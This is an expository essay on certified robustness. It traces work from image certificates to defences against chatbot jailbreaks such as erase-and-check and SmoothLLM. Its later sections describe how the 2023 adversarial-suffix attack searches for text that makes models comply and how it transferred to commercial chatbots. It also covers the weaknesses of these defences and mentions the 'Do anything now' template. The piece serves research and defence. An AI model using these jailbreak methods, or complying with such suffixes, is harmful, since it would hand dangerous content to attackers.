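In January 2023, six months before the attack on chatbots, Fredrikson's group published *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou et al., 2023), which presented what were, to the group's knowledge, the first deterministic certificates for ImageNet. Andy Zou and Zifan Wang, listed first and second on the attack paper, worked on it with Klas Leino and others. They started from the Lipschitz-bounded networks of 2021, which were small and shallow, and asked why making them deeper did not help.

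Deep networks usually rely on residual blocks, which add the output of a few layers, g(x), to the unchanged input x. If g stretches distances by at most K, the standard bound for the whole block is 1 + K. That bound is exact only if both parts stretch in the same direction, which rarely happens in many dimensions. If K is 1 and the two parts are at right angles, the block stretches distances by √2, about 1.41, but the bound is 2. Over twelve such blocks, the computed bound would be 4,096 and the true figure 64. Since the certified radius is the top class's lead divided by the bound, it would be 64 times too small.

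Hu and colleagues replaced g with a single linear layer and moved the non-linear step to the end of the block. The input plus a linear function of the input is linear, so they could estimate the stretch of the entire block directly instead of adding two separate bounds. Their design, LiResNet, certified 65.5%, 66.3% and 66.6% of CIFAR-10 at 6, 12 and 18 blocks. A plain network fell from 64.0% at 6 blocks to 59.2% at 12, and failed to train at 18. Conventional residual networks stayed near 60% at every depth.

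They also changed the training objective. The 2021 version pushed each picture away from only its closest wrong class. With 200 classes, the closest wrong class changed from one pass through the data to the next for more than 30% of the pictures early in training, so the network kept correcting one boundary while another moved closer. The new objective, EMMA, pushes each picture away from all wrong classes at once. For each wrong class, it requires only as much robustness as the network already has, up to the target budget, so training first gets the label right and then widens the margin. This made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, but it raised certified accuracy on a 200-class dataset from 28.8% to 30.3%.

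On ImageNet, the network certified 35.0% of pictures at a budget of 36/255, with an ordinary accuracy of 45.6%. It checked all 50,000 validation pictures in under a minute. Hu and colleagues acknowledged that smoothing certifies more pictures at the same budget. The gap grows with the budget. At 1.0, a LiResNet certified 14.2%, compared with 54.3% for the smoothing method of Carlini and colleagues.

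Hu and colleagues reported 66.9% on CIFAR-10, or 70.1% with training pictures made by a diffusion model. They presented 66.9% as a record for training without generated pictures, but Singla and Feizi (2022) had reported 67.1% two months earlier in *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness*.

### Size, data or better certificates?

The figures in the second column rose fastest after 2022, when researchers began combining larger networks with generated images. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, also from Fredrikson's group, reached 78.1% in October 2023, mainly through larger networks and more data. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reached 81.7% with a 512-million-parameter network.

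Results collected in the LipNeXt paper suggest how much each ingredient contributed. BRONet, a 2025 network, certified 70.6% without generated pictures and 78.3% with them at the same network size, so the pictures added nearly eight points. The choice of Lipschitz technique mattered much less. Seven techniques, all trained with generated pictures in networks of similar size, scored between 76.4% and 78.3%. Asher Trockman and Kolter introduced one of the seven in 2021, and it originally certified about 61%. In a larger network trained with generated pictures, it certified 77.7%, less than a point below the best of the seven.

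Most of the later rise therefore did not come from new ways of proving robustness. Hu and colleagues had made a similar complaint in 2023 about a rival network with 236 million parameters. When they put its layers into their own smaller design, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 59.5%, and they concluded that the rival had succeeded mostly because of its size.

Still, the gains deserve some credit. Theoretical work cited by Hu and colleagues indicates that a robust classifier needs many more parameters than an ordinary one, and that a tight Lipschitz certificate also needs extra capacity. Before LiResNet, deeper Lipschitz-bounded networks certified no more pictures than shallow ones, and removing that obstacle was a contribution to certification. LipNeXt removed another obstacle by making networks of one to two billion parameters practical to train. To do this, it builds layers from orthogonal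 matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, and keeps them orthogonal during training. It mixes neighbouring parts of a picture by shifting them sideways, which also preserves distances. The largest network certified 41.2% of ImageNet at 36/255 and 22.4% at a budget of 1.0. However, at roughly BRONet's size and without generated pictures, LipNeXt led BRONet on CIFAR-10 by only 0.6 points.

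Carlini and colleagues' 71.1% is harder to break down by cause, because both models were large and the classifier had been trained on images outside ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, they certified 63.8% using models trained only on that dataset, with the classifier adjusted to denoised images. The best earlier result without outside data was 60.4%, so outside data does not explain the whole improvement on CIFAR-10. They reported no such check for ImageNet.

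Increasing model size helps less as the perturbation budget grows. On CIFAR-10, without generated training images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy from 71.2% to 73.2% at a budget of 36/255, but lowered it from 45.9% to 43.3% at 108/255. The best result at 108/255, 49.0%, dates from 2022 and came from a network with much lower accuracy on unperturbed images.

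It makes no difference to a user whether an image is certified because of a theorem or a larger network. It could matter to a researcher deciding what to work on next, since a field's results can improve every year after its main mathematical ideas have settled. None of the Carnegie Mellon researchers gave this as a reason for turning to chatbots.

### The price of a guarantee

Certified classifiers still label fewer pictures correctly than ordinary ones, although the gap has narrowed.

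| Classifier | Dataset and ℓ2 budget | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard network | CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | none |
| LiResNet (2023) | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 82.1% | 70.1% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Standard network | ImageNet | 88.6% | none |
| Denoised smoothing with a diffusion model (2022) | ImageNet, 0.5 | 82.8% | 71.1% |
| LiResNet (2023) | ImageNet, 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
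| LipNeXt (2026) | ImageNet, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |

On ImageNet, smoothing lowers ordinary accuracy by about six points, while the best deterministic method lowers it by more than thirty and certifies against much smaller perturbations. In 2023, *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* acknowledged a noticeable gap between the two approaches but argued that nobody had shown it to be a fundamental limit of deterministic methods.

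Defences without a proof also achieve higher accuracy. In 2018, models trained with adversarial training classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Five years later, the best certified accuracy at that budget was still only 41.8%. Empirical defences have improved since 2018 too, partly through the same use of generated images.

Even the certified budgets are small for large pictures. An ImageNet picture cropped to 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker spreads an ℓ2 change of 0.5 evenly across them, each value moves by about a third of one brightness step. Covering every ℓ∞ change of up to one step requires an ℓ2 radius of about 1.5. The required radius grows with the square root of the number of values, so converting an ℓ2 certificate into an ℓ∞ one becomes less useful as pictures get larger.

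Testing smoothing also takes a lot of computation. Researchers usually report results for 500 pictures, or 1% of ImageNet's validation set. Carlini and colleagues used 1,000, with 10,000 noisy copies of each, and one pass through their two models took 1.5 seconds per picture on a high-end graphics card. With 500 pictures, a result of 57% has a margin of error of about four points, so the rise from 56% to 57% in 2020 may be chance. The jump to 71.1% is far too large to be chance.

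### A certifier with bugs

In 2025, *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* identified three flaws in the certification code that Leino and colleagues had released with their 2021 networks. Each flaw could make the code certify an input that was not robust.

One bug affected networks with very small weights. The Australian researchers who found it trained a non-robust network on MNIST, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. These changes cancel out, so the network was as fragile as before, but the program now computed a tiny Lipschitz bound. The program reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58. The researchers then constructed adversarial examples within that budget for 8,682 of the test images it had certified. Someone could use this bug to pass off a fragile network as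 robust.

Another bug made the program certify an input at any budget if all classes scored the same. An attacker who knows the network's weights can search for an input that gives every class a score of zero, and the researchers found such inputs for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The third flaw was that rounding could turn a very small Lipschitz bound into zero.

The researchers wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a proof that the code meets its specification. The new program calculates with exact fractions, which removes rounding errors from the certification step. It also replaces power iteration, the original method for measuring how far a layer can stretch its input. Power iteration approaches the true value from below, so stopping early can give a bound that is too small. The verified method is slower but always gives a valid upper bound,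 and it has to run only once per network. The program handles only simple fully connected networks, and its designers note that some rounding issues remain.

The attacks require rigged weights or a specially constructed input, so the published accuracies of honestly trained networks are probably close to correct. But LiResNet also relied on power iteration, so its certificates rest on an estimated bound.

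### Where progress had stalled by July 2023

"Stagnation" accurately describes only some settings. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, convex relaxation and related training methods had been stuck near 35% since 2021, and the record across all kinds of network had risen by less than two points since 2022. Smoothing on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 had plateaued in 2019. But the record for smoothing on ImageNet at 0.5 had jumped 14 points in June 2022, and deterministic certificates at 36/255 were still improving in 2026.

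Kolter's early work on convex relaxation belongs to the family of methods that stalled, but he had also co-written the paper behind the jump in certified accuracy on ImageNet, 13 months before the attack on chatbots. A lack of results is an even weaker explanation for why Zou, Wang and Fredrikson turned to language models, because they had extended their own method to ImageNet only six months before the attack.

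## Why image certificates did not carry over to chatbots

Certified accuracy was still rising in several settings when the Carnegie Mellon researchers published their attack on chatbots, but none of those certificates could protect a chatbot. Image certificates depend on assumptions that are reasonable for photographs but fail for text. By October 2023, two other teams had nevertheless proposed guarantees for language models, each for a narrower problem in which a proof was possible.

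### A lower bound on accuracy under attack

A certificate covers a single input, but anyone deploying a classifier wants to know how it will do on all the inputs it receives, including altered ones. Mangal and colleagues noted that researchers often left this wider guarantee unspecified, and they stated it as a theorem:

VRA(F, D) ≤ Acc(F, D′)

Here D is the distribution of ordinary inputs, and D′ is any distribution an attacker can produce from it by changing each input by at most ε. VRA is the certified accuracy of the classifier F on the ordinary inputs, and Acc is the share of the altered inputs that F labels correctly. The attacker may study each input before choosing a change, and may choose at random. If F has a certified accuracy of 70%, it will be right at least 70% of the time under any attack that stays within ε.

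The theorem assumes that inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart, and that the true label does not change within ε of any ordinary input. Both assumptions are plausible when ε is small, since a change too faint to notice does not turn a cat into a dog. The second implies the first, because if a cat picture and a dog picture were less than 2ε apart, the picture halfway between them would be within ε of both and would need both labels.

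F is right about an altered picture if its answer matches that picture's true label. By the second assumption, this label is the same as the original picture's, so F is right if its answer matches the original label. Even if the attacker always finds the worst change within the budget, which can only lower the accuracy, F still gets right every picture it had labelled correctly with a certificate, because the certificate guarantees that no change within the budget alters its answer. F may get other pictures right too, so its accuracy under attack is at least its certified accuracy.

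Researchers can only estimate certified accuracy from a test set, but the error is small. With 10,000 test pictures, a standard statistical bound puts the estimate within about 1.4 points of the true figure 95% of the time.

In a companion result, Mangal and colleagues proved that if a classifier answers only when it can certify its answer, any answer it gives is the one it would have given to the unaltered picture. A similar guarantee for a chatbot would be very useful, because it would mean that no trick in the wording had changed its decision to answer.

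### What the theorem needs and a conversation lacks

The first difficulty is measuring the distance between two requests. Image certificates rely on the assumption that inputs a small distance apart should be treated the same way. If distance is the number of words that differ, this assumption fails at a single word, because "How do I poison rats?" and "How do I poison guests?" call for different responses. A small limit on the number of changed words also excludes harmful requests that have been completely reworded, which the chatbot should still refuse.

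Earlier certificates for text avoided the problem by considering only attacks that replaced words with listed synonyms, as Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) note in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. This restriction makes sense for a program that rates film reviews, because the attacker wants the review to read the same to a person, but someone who wants instructions for a bomb does not care how odd the request looks. The 2023 attack added suffixes of about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) to harmful requests that averaged about 16 tokens.

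The theorem behind an image certificate also assumes a limit on how much an attacker can change the input, but a chatbot's attacker may type anything. Rando and colleagues note that some researchers even let the attacker retrain the model to stop it refusing. This would be pointless with an image classifier, since anyone able to retrain it could make it inaccurate.

Local robustness compares two labels, but a chatbot can refuse or comply in many different words. Researchers therefore add a judge, a function that returns 1 if a response is objectionable and 0 if it isn't. Robey's lecture slides, *Robustness in the age of LLMs*, list three ways to build one: look for a particular phrase in the response, ask another language model, or train a classifier for the purpose. None of these defines harm, so a proof that uses such a judge is only about the judge's output. Rando and colleagues point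 out that many judges count any response other than a refusal as a successful attack, even a harmless one. They add that people without expert knowledge also struggle to tell whether bomb-making instructions would work.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues, at Harvard and the University of Maryland, avoided several of these difficulties by certifying a filter placed in front of the chatbot. The filter has only two outputs, "harmful" and "safe", and they guaranteed only the "harmful" one, because an attacker wants a harmful request to pass as safe but has little reason to make a safe request look harmful.

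Their method, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the prompt and on versions of it with tokens removed. If the filter flags any version, the system rejects the prompt. In the simplest setting, the attacker can only add tokens at the end, and the method removes one token from the end, then two, and so on up to a limit d. If the attacker added six tokens and d is at least six, one of the versions checked is the original harmful request. The system is therefore at least as likely to reject the attacked prompt as the filter is to flag the original request.

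This guarantee holds for every suffix of up to d tokens. It needs no measure of similarity between texts and no assumption about how the attack works. Certified accuracy is also easy to measure, because it equals the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues used requests that Zou and colleagues had compiled for their attack. With Llama 2, a language model from Meta, as the filter, they certified 92% of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller text classifier, flagged all 120 of its test requests after training on the other 400.

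The certificate had practical value, because without the erasing step, adversarial suffixes of 20 tokens made the DistilBERT filter label every harmful request as safe.

However, a filter that flagged every prompt as harmful would get a perfect certificate, so the figures mean little without the rate at which it wrongly rejects safe prompts. When the system erased up to 20 tokens from the end of each prompt, it wrongly rejected about 3% of safe prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and about 2% with DistilBERT. ChatGPT wrote these safe prompts, and the published examples, such as requests to describe Marie Curie's life or explain solar energy, are an easier test than a nurse's question about fatal doses would be.

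Checking more versions also creates more chances for a false alarm. Suppose a filter has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each version of a safe prompt, independently of the others. It would reject about 2% of safe prompts if it checked 21 versions of each, and almost 99% if it checked 4,526. Real errors are not independent, and Kumar and colleagues reduced them by training DistilBERT on shortened versions of safe prompts. Llama 2 had no such training, and its accuracy on safe prompts fell faster as the number of versions grew.

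The number of versions of a prompt that the system must check depends on where the attacker can add tokens. If the attacker can only add a suffix of up to 20 tokens, the system runs the filter 21 times, once on the full prompt and once after removing each possible suffix length. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the system has to try removing every possible combination of tokens. For a 30-token prompt with up to three inserted tokens, that means 1 + 30 + 435 + 4,060 = 4,526 versions. Allowing six inserted tokens raises this to 768,212. On the shorter prompts that Kumar and colleagues tested, checking for six inserted tokens took DistilBERT an average of 28 seconds per prompt on a high-end graphics card, compared with a third of a second for two.

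They also analyzed a version of the system that uses a majority vote, as randomized smoothing does for images. If it removes up to d tokens, it can certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens, because part of a longer suffix can remain in most of the shortened versions and make them look harmless. The limit is often lower in practice, because removing a few tokens from a request for a bomb tutorial can delete the mention of a bomb, leaving few versions that count as harmful. Rejecting a prompt when any one version is flagged avoids this problem. This rule works because refusing harmful requests is a one-sided task, unlike choosing among ten classes of picture.

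The guarantee does not cover harmful requests that the filter misses even when nothing has been added to them, which was 8% of them with Llama 2. It does not cover rewording either, because erasing words cannot recover the original request. Long additions are also a problem. Kumar and colleagues tested additions of up to 30 tokens, but a well-known role-play template called "Do anything now", which tells the chatbot to act as a character without rules, runs to more than 150 words in Robey's slides.

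They also proposed faster variants that give up the guarantee. One, which checks a random 30% of the shortened versions, still caught more than 90% of attacked prompts. They wrote that many applications may not need a certificate, and that a faster method that works well in tests may be preferable. Developers of image classifiers had made much the same choice.

### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) stayed closer to the image methods. All four researchers were at the University of Pennsylvania, including Eric Wong, Kolter's co-author on convex relaxation. They thought erase-and-check promising but too slow for long prompts. Their own method relies on how easily gibberish suffixes break. Randomly changing a small share of a suffix's characters often cut the attack's success rate by more than a factor of ten.

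SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt and randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the defender does not know whether there is a suffix or where it begins. The chatbot answers every copy, a judge marks each answer as objectionable or not, and the system returns one of the answers with the majority label.

If each copy independently defeats the attack with probability 0.7, the chance that at least three out of five do so is

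0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.84.

Voting raises a success probability of 0.9 per copy to 0.99, but when most copies fail it lowers the odds further, for example from 0.4 to 0.32.

Robey and colleagues calculate the probability for one copy by assuming that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. Under that assumption, they can find the probability by counting. In their experiments with Llama 2, the average attacked prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If k is 8, one copy defeats the attack about 78% of the time, and the defense succeeds about 99% of the time with ten copies. If k is 12, one copy defeats the attack only about 9% of the time, and the defense succeeds less than once in a thousand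 times with ten copies.

This guarantee is much weaker than the one Cohen and colleagues proved for images. Their theorem needs only the vote shares, which a defender can measure, whereas the SmoothLLM formula needs k, which depends on the attack the attacker chooses. A suffix that still works after many of its characters are altered does not disprove the SmoothLLM theorem, because the theorem never applied to it. Robey and colleagues call the assumption a simplification and use the formula mainly to choose settings, but *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still states the certificate under the same assumption.

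The main measured drawback for ordinary users was lost accuracy. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2 fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies of each question and 5% of the characters changed in each copy. Changing more characters lowered accuracy further and sometimes led the chatbot to reply that the question was a series of unrelated words, which several common judges count as a successful jailbreak. The system also has to generate an answer for every copy.

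In the researchers' own tests, SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of the 2023 attack to below 1%. It reduced the success rate by only about half, on both GPT-4 and the open chatbot Vicuna, for an attack in which another language model writes persuasive requests in ordinary English.

Robey and colleagues also tested their defence against an attack designed specifically for it. The defence's random character changes block the gradient, so the researchers attacked a smooth approximation and tried the resulting suffixes on the real defence. These were no stronger than ordinary suffixes. Athalye and colleagues had broken image defences with a similar approach in 2018. The designers' failure to break their own defence is useful evidence, but a better approximation might still succeed.

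Two years later, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the k-unstable assumption directly on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. They found no number of changed characters at which the attacks abruptly stopped working. Success faded gradually. For one type of change on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

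which falls to 5% at about six changed characters and levels off at 1.3%.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k or more characters have changed. The defender measures how often attacks succeed as more characters change, picks k and ε from that curve, and calculates how often the vote should succeed. The weaker assumption fits the data better, but the result no longer covers attacks nobody has tried. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the altered copies, and they acknowledge that their curves may not apply to other attacks or models.

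The formula also requires an ε that holds for each suffix separately, but the curve is an average over many suffixes. An average success rate of 5% could mean that every suffix works on 5% of its altered copies, in which case voting removes nearly all the risk. It could also mean that one suffix in 20 works on almost every copy. Voting would not stop that suffix, which is the kind an attacker would look for.

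### Certificates from 2024 to 2026

Later researchers looked for ways to change a prompt that would disrupt an attack without spoiling the question. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) used rewrites meant to preserve the prompt's meaning instead of random character changes. In experiments on three models and three attacks, it reported the best balance between robustness and ordinary performance among the defences compared. This result is empirical, and proving that a rewrite always preserves meaning would require a formal definition of similarity, which nobody has.

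In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) returned to certifying against a limited number of changes. They divide a prompt into a fixed part and a part that the attacker can alter, and their certificate covers changes to the second part. They obtain it by randomly deleting text and voting over the results.

Such certificates rely on a majority vote over copies of the prompt that each keep only a few randomly chosen words. If an attacker replaces three words of a 50-word prompt and each copy keeps five words, about 72% of the copies contain none of the attacker's words, so the attack cannot affect them. If refusal would have won more than 78% of the votes on the original prompt, it must still win a majority. Unlike the SmoothLLM formula, this guarantee requires no assumption about how the attack works. But if the attacker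 replaces 20 of the 50 words, only about 7% of the copies contain none of them, which is too few to guarantee a majority.

A chatbot that sees five words out of 50 will also struggle to answer ordinary questions. Cheng and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model to handle missing text, much as Carlini and colleagues cleaned up noisy pictures before classifying them. They report that the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama 3 fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. They also report that the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for methods that alter characters. These results come from tests against particular attacks, so they do not show how many requests the certificate covers. The abstract also mistakenly lists the 2023 attack as a defence, which is a small reason to wait for independent tests.

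Fredrikson's group favoured a Lipschitz-bounded language model, but Mangal and colleagues note that the standard attention mechanism, which lets a transformer relate the words in a text to one another, has no Lipschitz bound. Researchers have built modified versions that do, but as of 2023 these had not outperformed simpler networks on images. Even a successful version would only limit the effect of small numerical changes to the model's internal representation of words. Users cannot make such changes, because replacing one word with another moves the representation by a jump, and adding 20 words changes its length.

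### Principle or effort?

The main obstacle was that nobody can prove a chatbot never gives harmful answers without first formally defining which answers are harmful, and more computing power does not supply that definition. Researchers can instead prove a narrower claim. Kumar and colleagues did so within about two months of the attack, with a proof of only a few lines, so the problem was not a lack of talent or attention. Further work could still make filters faster and more accurate, and let them cover longer additions to prompts.

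Image certificates, like text ones, are narrow. Resistance to a 20-token suffix is a reasonable minimum for a chatbot, just as resistance to invisible changes is for an image classifier. But unlike the image guarantee, the text guarantee takes no effort to get around, because an attacker can just type a different sentence.

According to Rando and colleagues, some researchers think a formal guarantee is unnecessary because several imperfect defences together could make successful attacks rare enough. Rando and colleagues recommend studying small, formally defined problems if the aim is scientific understanding. They warn that if researchers can't solve those, they have little hope of solving the vaguer ones.

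They make an exception for attacks. Showing that a chatbot will produce clearly dangerous content can be valuable even when nobody can define harm precisely, because one obvious example is enough. A defender needs a precise definition before proving that a defense works. An attack was therefore a much easier result to state and check for someone moving from image certificates to chatbots in 2023. This may help explain why Kolter and Fredrikson's groups began with one, although this is an inference from the theory, not a reason they gave.

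## What the 2023 attack experiments found

In early 2023 nobody knew whether aligned language models could withstand automated attacks or whether the existing attacks were just too weak to break them. Robustness researchers had faced this problem with image classifiers, where some defences had looked strong only because the attacks on them had stalled. By the end of July, the Carnegie Mellon researchers had an attack that made two open models comply with requests they would normally refuse, and it also worked on several commercial chatbots.

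### Weak attacks or strong models?

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues posted *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* in June 2023, a month before the Carnegie Mellon attack. They first ran two existing automated attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on three language models: GPT-2, an older model with no training as a chatbot; a version of Meta's LLaMA that could chat but had no training to refuse; and Vicuna, a LLaMA model that its developers had fine-tuned to avoid harmful output. Each attack could change up to 30 tokens, and it succeeded if the model then produced a chosen toxic phrase.

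ARCA, the stronger of the two attacks, succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, 61% on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna when the altered text came after the user's question. GBDA succeeded 1% of the time on Vicuna. These low rates do not prove that fine-tuning had made Vicuna robust.

Carlini and colleagues tested two attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on puzzles they knew had solutions. GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", for example, but a few unusual openings make it produce a closing bracket instead. The researchers found such rare cases by brute force, trying up to a million short texts for each puzzle. They then ran the attacks to search for any text with the same effect. ARCA solved 11.1% of the puzzles and GBDA 3.1%. Even when allowed ten times as many tokens as the known solution, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%.

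GPT-2 had no training to refuse anything, so these failures came from weaknesses in the attacks. If an attack misses most of the known solutions on an easy model, its failure on a harder model doesn't show that no solutions exist. The puzzles may exaggerate the weakness, though. Each required one particular output that the model produced about once in a million tries, whereas a chatbot can comply with a harmful request in many different words.

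The team had more success with models that accept pictures as well as text. They used a standard method for attacking image classifiers, adjusting the pixels until the model began its answer with a chosen harmful phrase. The attack worked every time on all four models they tried. For one of them, LLaVA, it needed an average ℓ2 change of only 0.86 from the starting picture, compared with 2.5 to 3.9 for the others.

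Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would succeed too. They reasoned that the altered pictures had put the language model into internal states that led to harmful output, so some text might do the same. This does not strictly follow, because a picture can push the model into almost any internal state, while words can reach only a scattered few. Kolter made the related point in his December 2023 talk that an attack designed directly on a model's internal representation of words usually matches no real words.

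### What the new attack borrowed

An answer to the June conjecture came within weeks. The July announcements name four authors, Zou, Wang, Kolter and Fredrikson, and Carlini and Nasr appear as authors on the December revision. Two groups with a background in robustness had probably noticed the same gap separately, since a month is very little time for the June conjecture to have prompted a project of this kind.

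The attack automatically searches for text that, when added to a harmful request, makes a model begin to comply. Once a model begins to comply, it usually continues. The researchers run the search using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and then try the resulting text on other models.

Much of this came from work on images. An image attacker looks for the change within the budget that most increases the classifier's error, and the new search similarly looked for the added text that made a compliant opening most likely. People who write jailbreaks by hand start from a guess about what might persuade a chatbot, but a worst-case search doesn't require one. The researchers also used gradients, as image attackers do, although gradients are only a rough guide for text. They then tested whether the attacks worked on other models, as Szegedy and colleagues had done with altered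 pictures a decade earlier.

None of these ideas was a certificate, but researchers who publish certificates also attack their own networks. Kolter's and Fredrikson's groups had done this for years, so they were well prepared for a problem that required a stronger attack.

It is less clear how much their expertise mattered. Zou and colleagues write that every part of the method already existed in a similar form, and that combining the parts carefully made it work. In his talk, Kolter described the search as roughly the simplest thing one could do with gradients, and said his group's more elaborate ideas had so far not done much better.

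The method was simple enough that someone could have found it earlier. Zou and colleagues suggest that no one did because earlier researchers had mostly tried to fool text classifiers, such as programs that rate reviews. Those attacks had to preserve the meaning of the text, so adding gibberish didn't count, whereas any added text that makes a chatbot provide harmful content is a success. There was also little reason to extract forbidden answers from language models until they could give useful ones. This is the researchers' guess, but it fits the dates, since the closest earlier methods were from 2017 and 2020. It supports the rise of language models as an explanation for the turn, because the main change was in the target.

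### Results on open models

To measure how often their attacks succeeded, Zou and colleagues built AdvBench, a benchmark of 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful behaviours. The strings include threats and insults, and an attack succeeds if the model reproduces the string exactly. The behaviours are written as instructions, and any reasonable attempt to follow one counts as a success. The researchers wrote some of the examples and had an uncensored language model produce the rest.

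The researchers compared their attack with three earlier methods, GBDA, PEZ and AutoPrompt. For the strings, they ran a separate search for each of 100 targets. For the behaviours, they searched for one suffix that worked on a small set of requests, then tried it on 100 requests not used in the search.

| Method | Vicuna-7B, exact strings | Vicuna-7B, new behaviours | Llama-2-7B-Chat, exact strings | Llama-2-7B-Chat, new behaviours |
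| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GBDA | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 98% | 3% | 35% |
| New attack | 88% | 98% | 57% | 84% |

On Vicuna, AutoPrompt did as well as the new attack on unseen behaviours. The researchers had given AutoPrompt the rest of their approach, including the goal of making the model begin its reply compliantly, so choosing that goal probably explains much of the success on Vicuna. The search method made a large difference on Llama 2, where the new attack succeeded on 84 of the 100 requests and AutoPrompt on 35, a gap too large to be chance. However, each figure comes from a single suffix, and another run of the same search might do noticeably better or worse.

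A single suffix that works on 84 new requests is more worrying than 84 separate suffixes would be, because it seems to weaken the model's general tendency to refuse, and someone with no technical skill could copy it.

An attack counted as successful if the model tried to comply. This shows that refusal training can fail, but not that the answer was accurate or dangerous. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that models differ in their ability to give correct instructions, and that people sometimes had to judge whether a response was a refusal. After his hotwiring demonstration in December, Kolter said he had no idea whether ChatGPT's instructions were right. In June, Carlini and colleagues had used an even cruder test, which only checked whether the chosen toxic words appeared. One Vicuna response that passed contained profanity directed at the user, followed by a claim to be kidding.

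### Transfer to commercial chatbots

The most widely reported result seems to have been unplanned. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the team first broke Meta's open chatbot. While they were discussing this, Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT, and to their surprise it worked. Fredrikson said that they "didn't set out to attack proprietary large language models". University press offices like stories of accidental discovery, but if this account is right, the project began as a technical problem about open models. The danger to commercial products then gave the researchers a reason to continue.

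They went on to test the attack systematically on five commercial models, using 388 harmful requests.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Best single short suffix | 47.4% | 34.5% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of several suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

These figures come from the paper's table of transfer results. In the running text, Zou and colleagues also give 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, and in the introduction they write that the attack reached "up to 84%" on the two models. The differences are small, but the attack worked on less than half of the requests to GPT-4 according to the table and more than half according to the 53.6% figure.

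In the bottom row, a request counts as a success if any of the suffixes worked on it. An attacker can make several attempts, so this is a reasonable measure of risk, but it overstates how often a single attempt works. In December, Kolter told his audience that the demonstration on GPT-3.5 worked about half the time, close to the 47.4% in the middle row.

The PaLM-2 success rates were counted even more leniently. The researchers set the model to answer with some randomness, collected eight answers to each prompt, and counted a success if any of them complied. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of complying, at least one of the eight would comply 34% of the time. But PaLM-2 never complied with the plain requests, so the extra attempts alone cannot explain the result.

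Claude 2 complied with only about eight of the 388 requests. Zou and colleagues admitted that this result and the lower success rate on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 counted somewhat against the prediction that attacks would keep beating every aligned model. They suspected that part of the difference came from their use of Vicuna in the search. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which made it a partial copy of ChatGPT. Researchers already knew that attacks on image classifiers transfer especially well between a network and its copy. Claude's chat interface also appeared to block some harmful requests before they reached the model, although its API did not.

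The researchers got Claude 2 to give a harmful answer after some extra work by hand. Kolter inferred that the automatic search was not yet good enough, because an ideal search should find anything a person can. That argument is only partly convincing, since the manual work included a step earlier in the conversation, while the search could change only the text added to the request. Still, Carlini and colleagues had shown in June how misleading a failed attack can be as evidence of robustness. Without access to Claude's parameters, the researchers could not run the search on it directly, so their result does not show whether Claude was robust or merely different from Vicuna.

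### Why did the attack transfer?

In his talk, Kolter went through three possible reasons why the attack transferred between models and said that nobody knew the answer. He dismissed similar model designs as the cause. He thought Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers might matter, but it could not explain why the attack also worked on models from companies other than OpenAI.

Kolter considered shared training data the most likely reason that the same attack could work on several models. Developers train their models on much of the same internet text, which may contain patterns that mean nothing to a person but help a model predict the next word. If several models learn the same pattern, text that exploits it could affect them all. Other researchers had already proposed this explanation for adversarial images.

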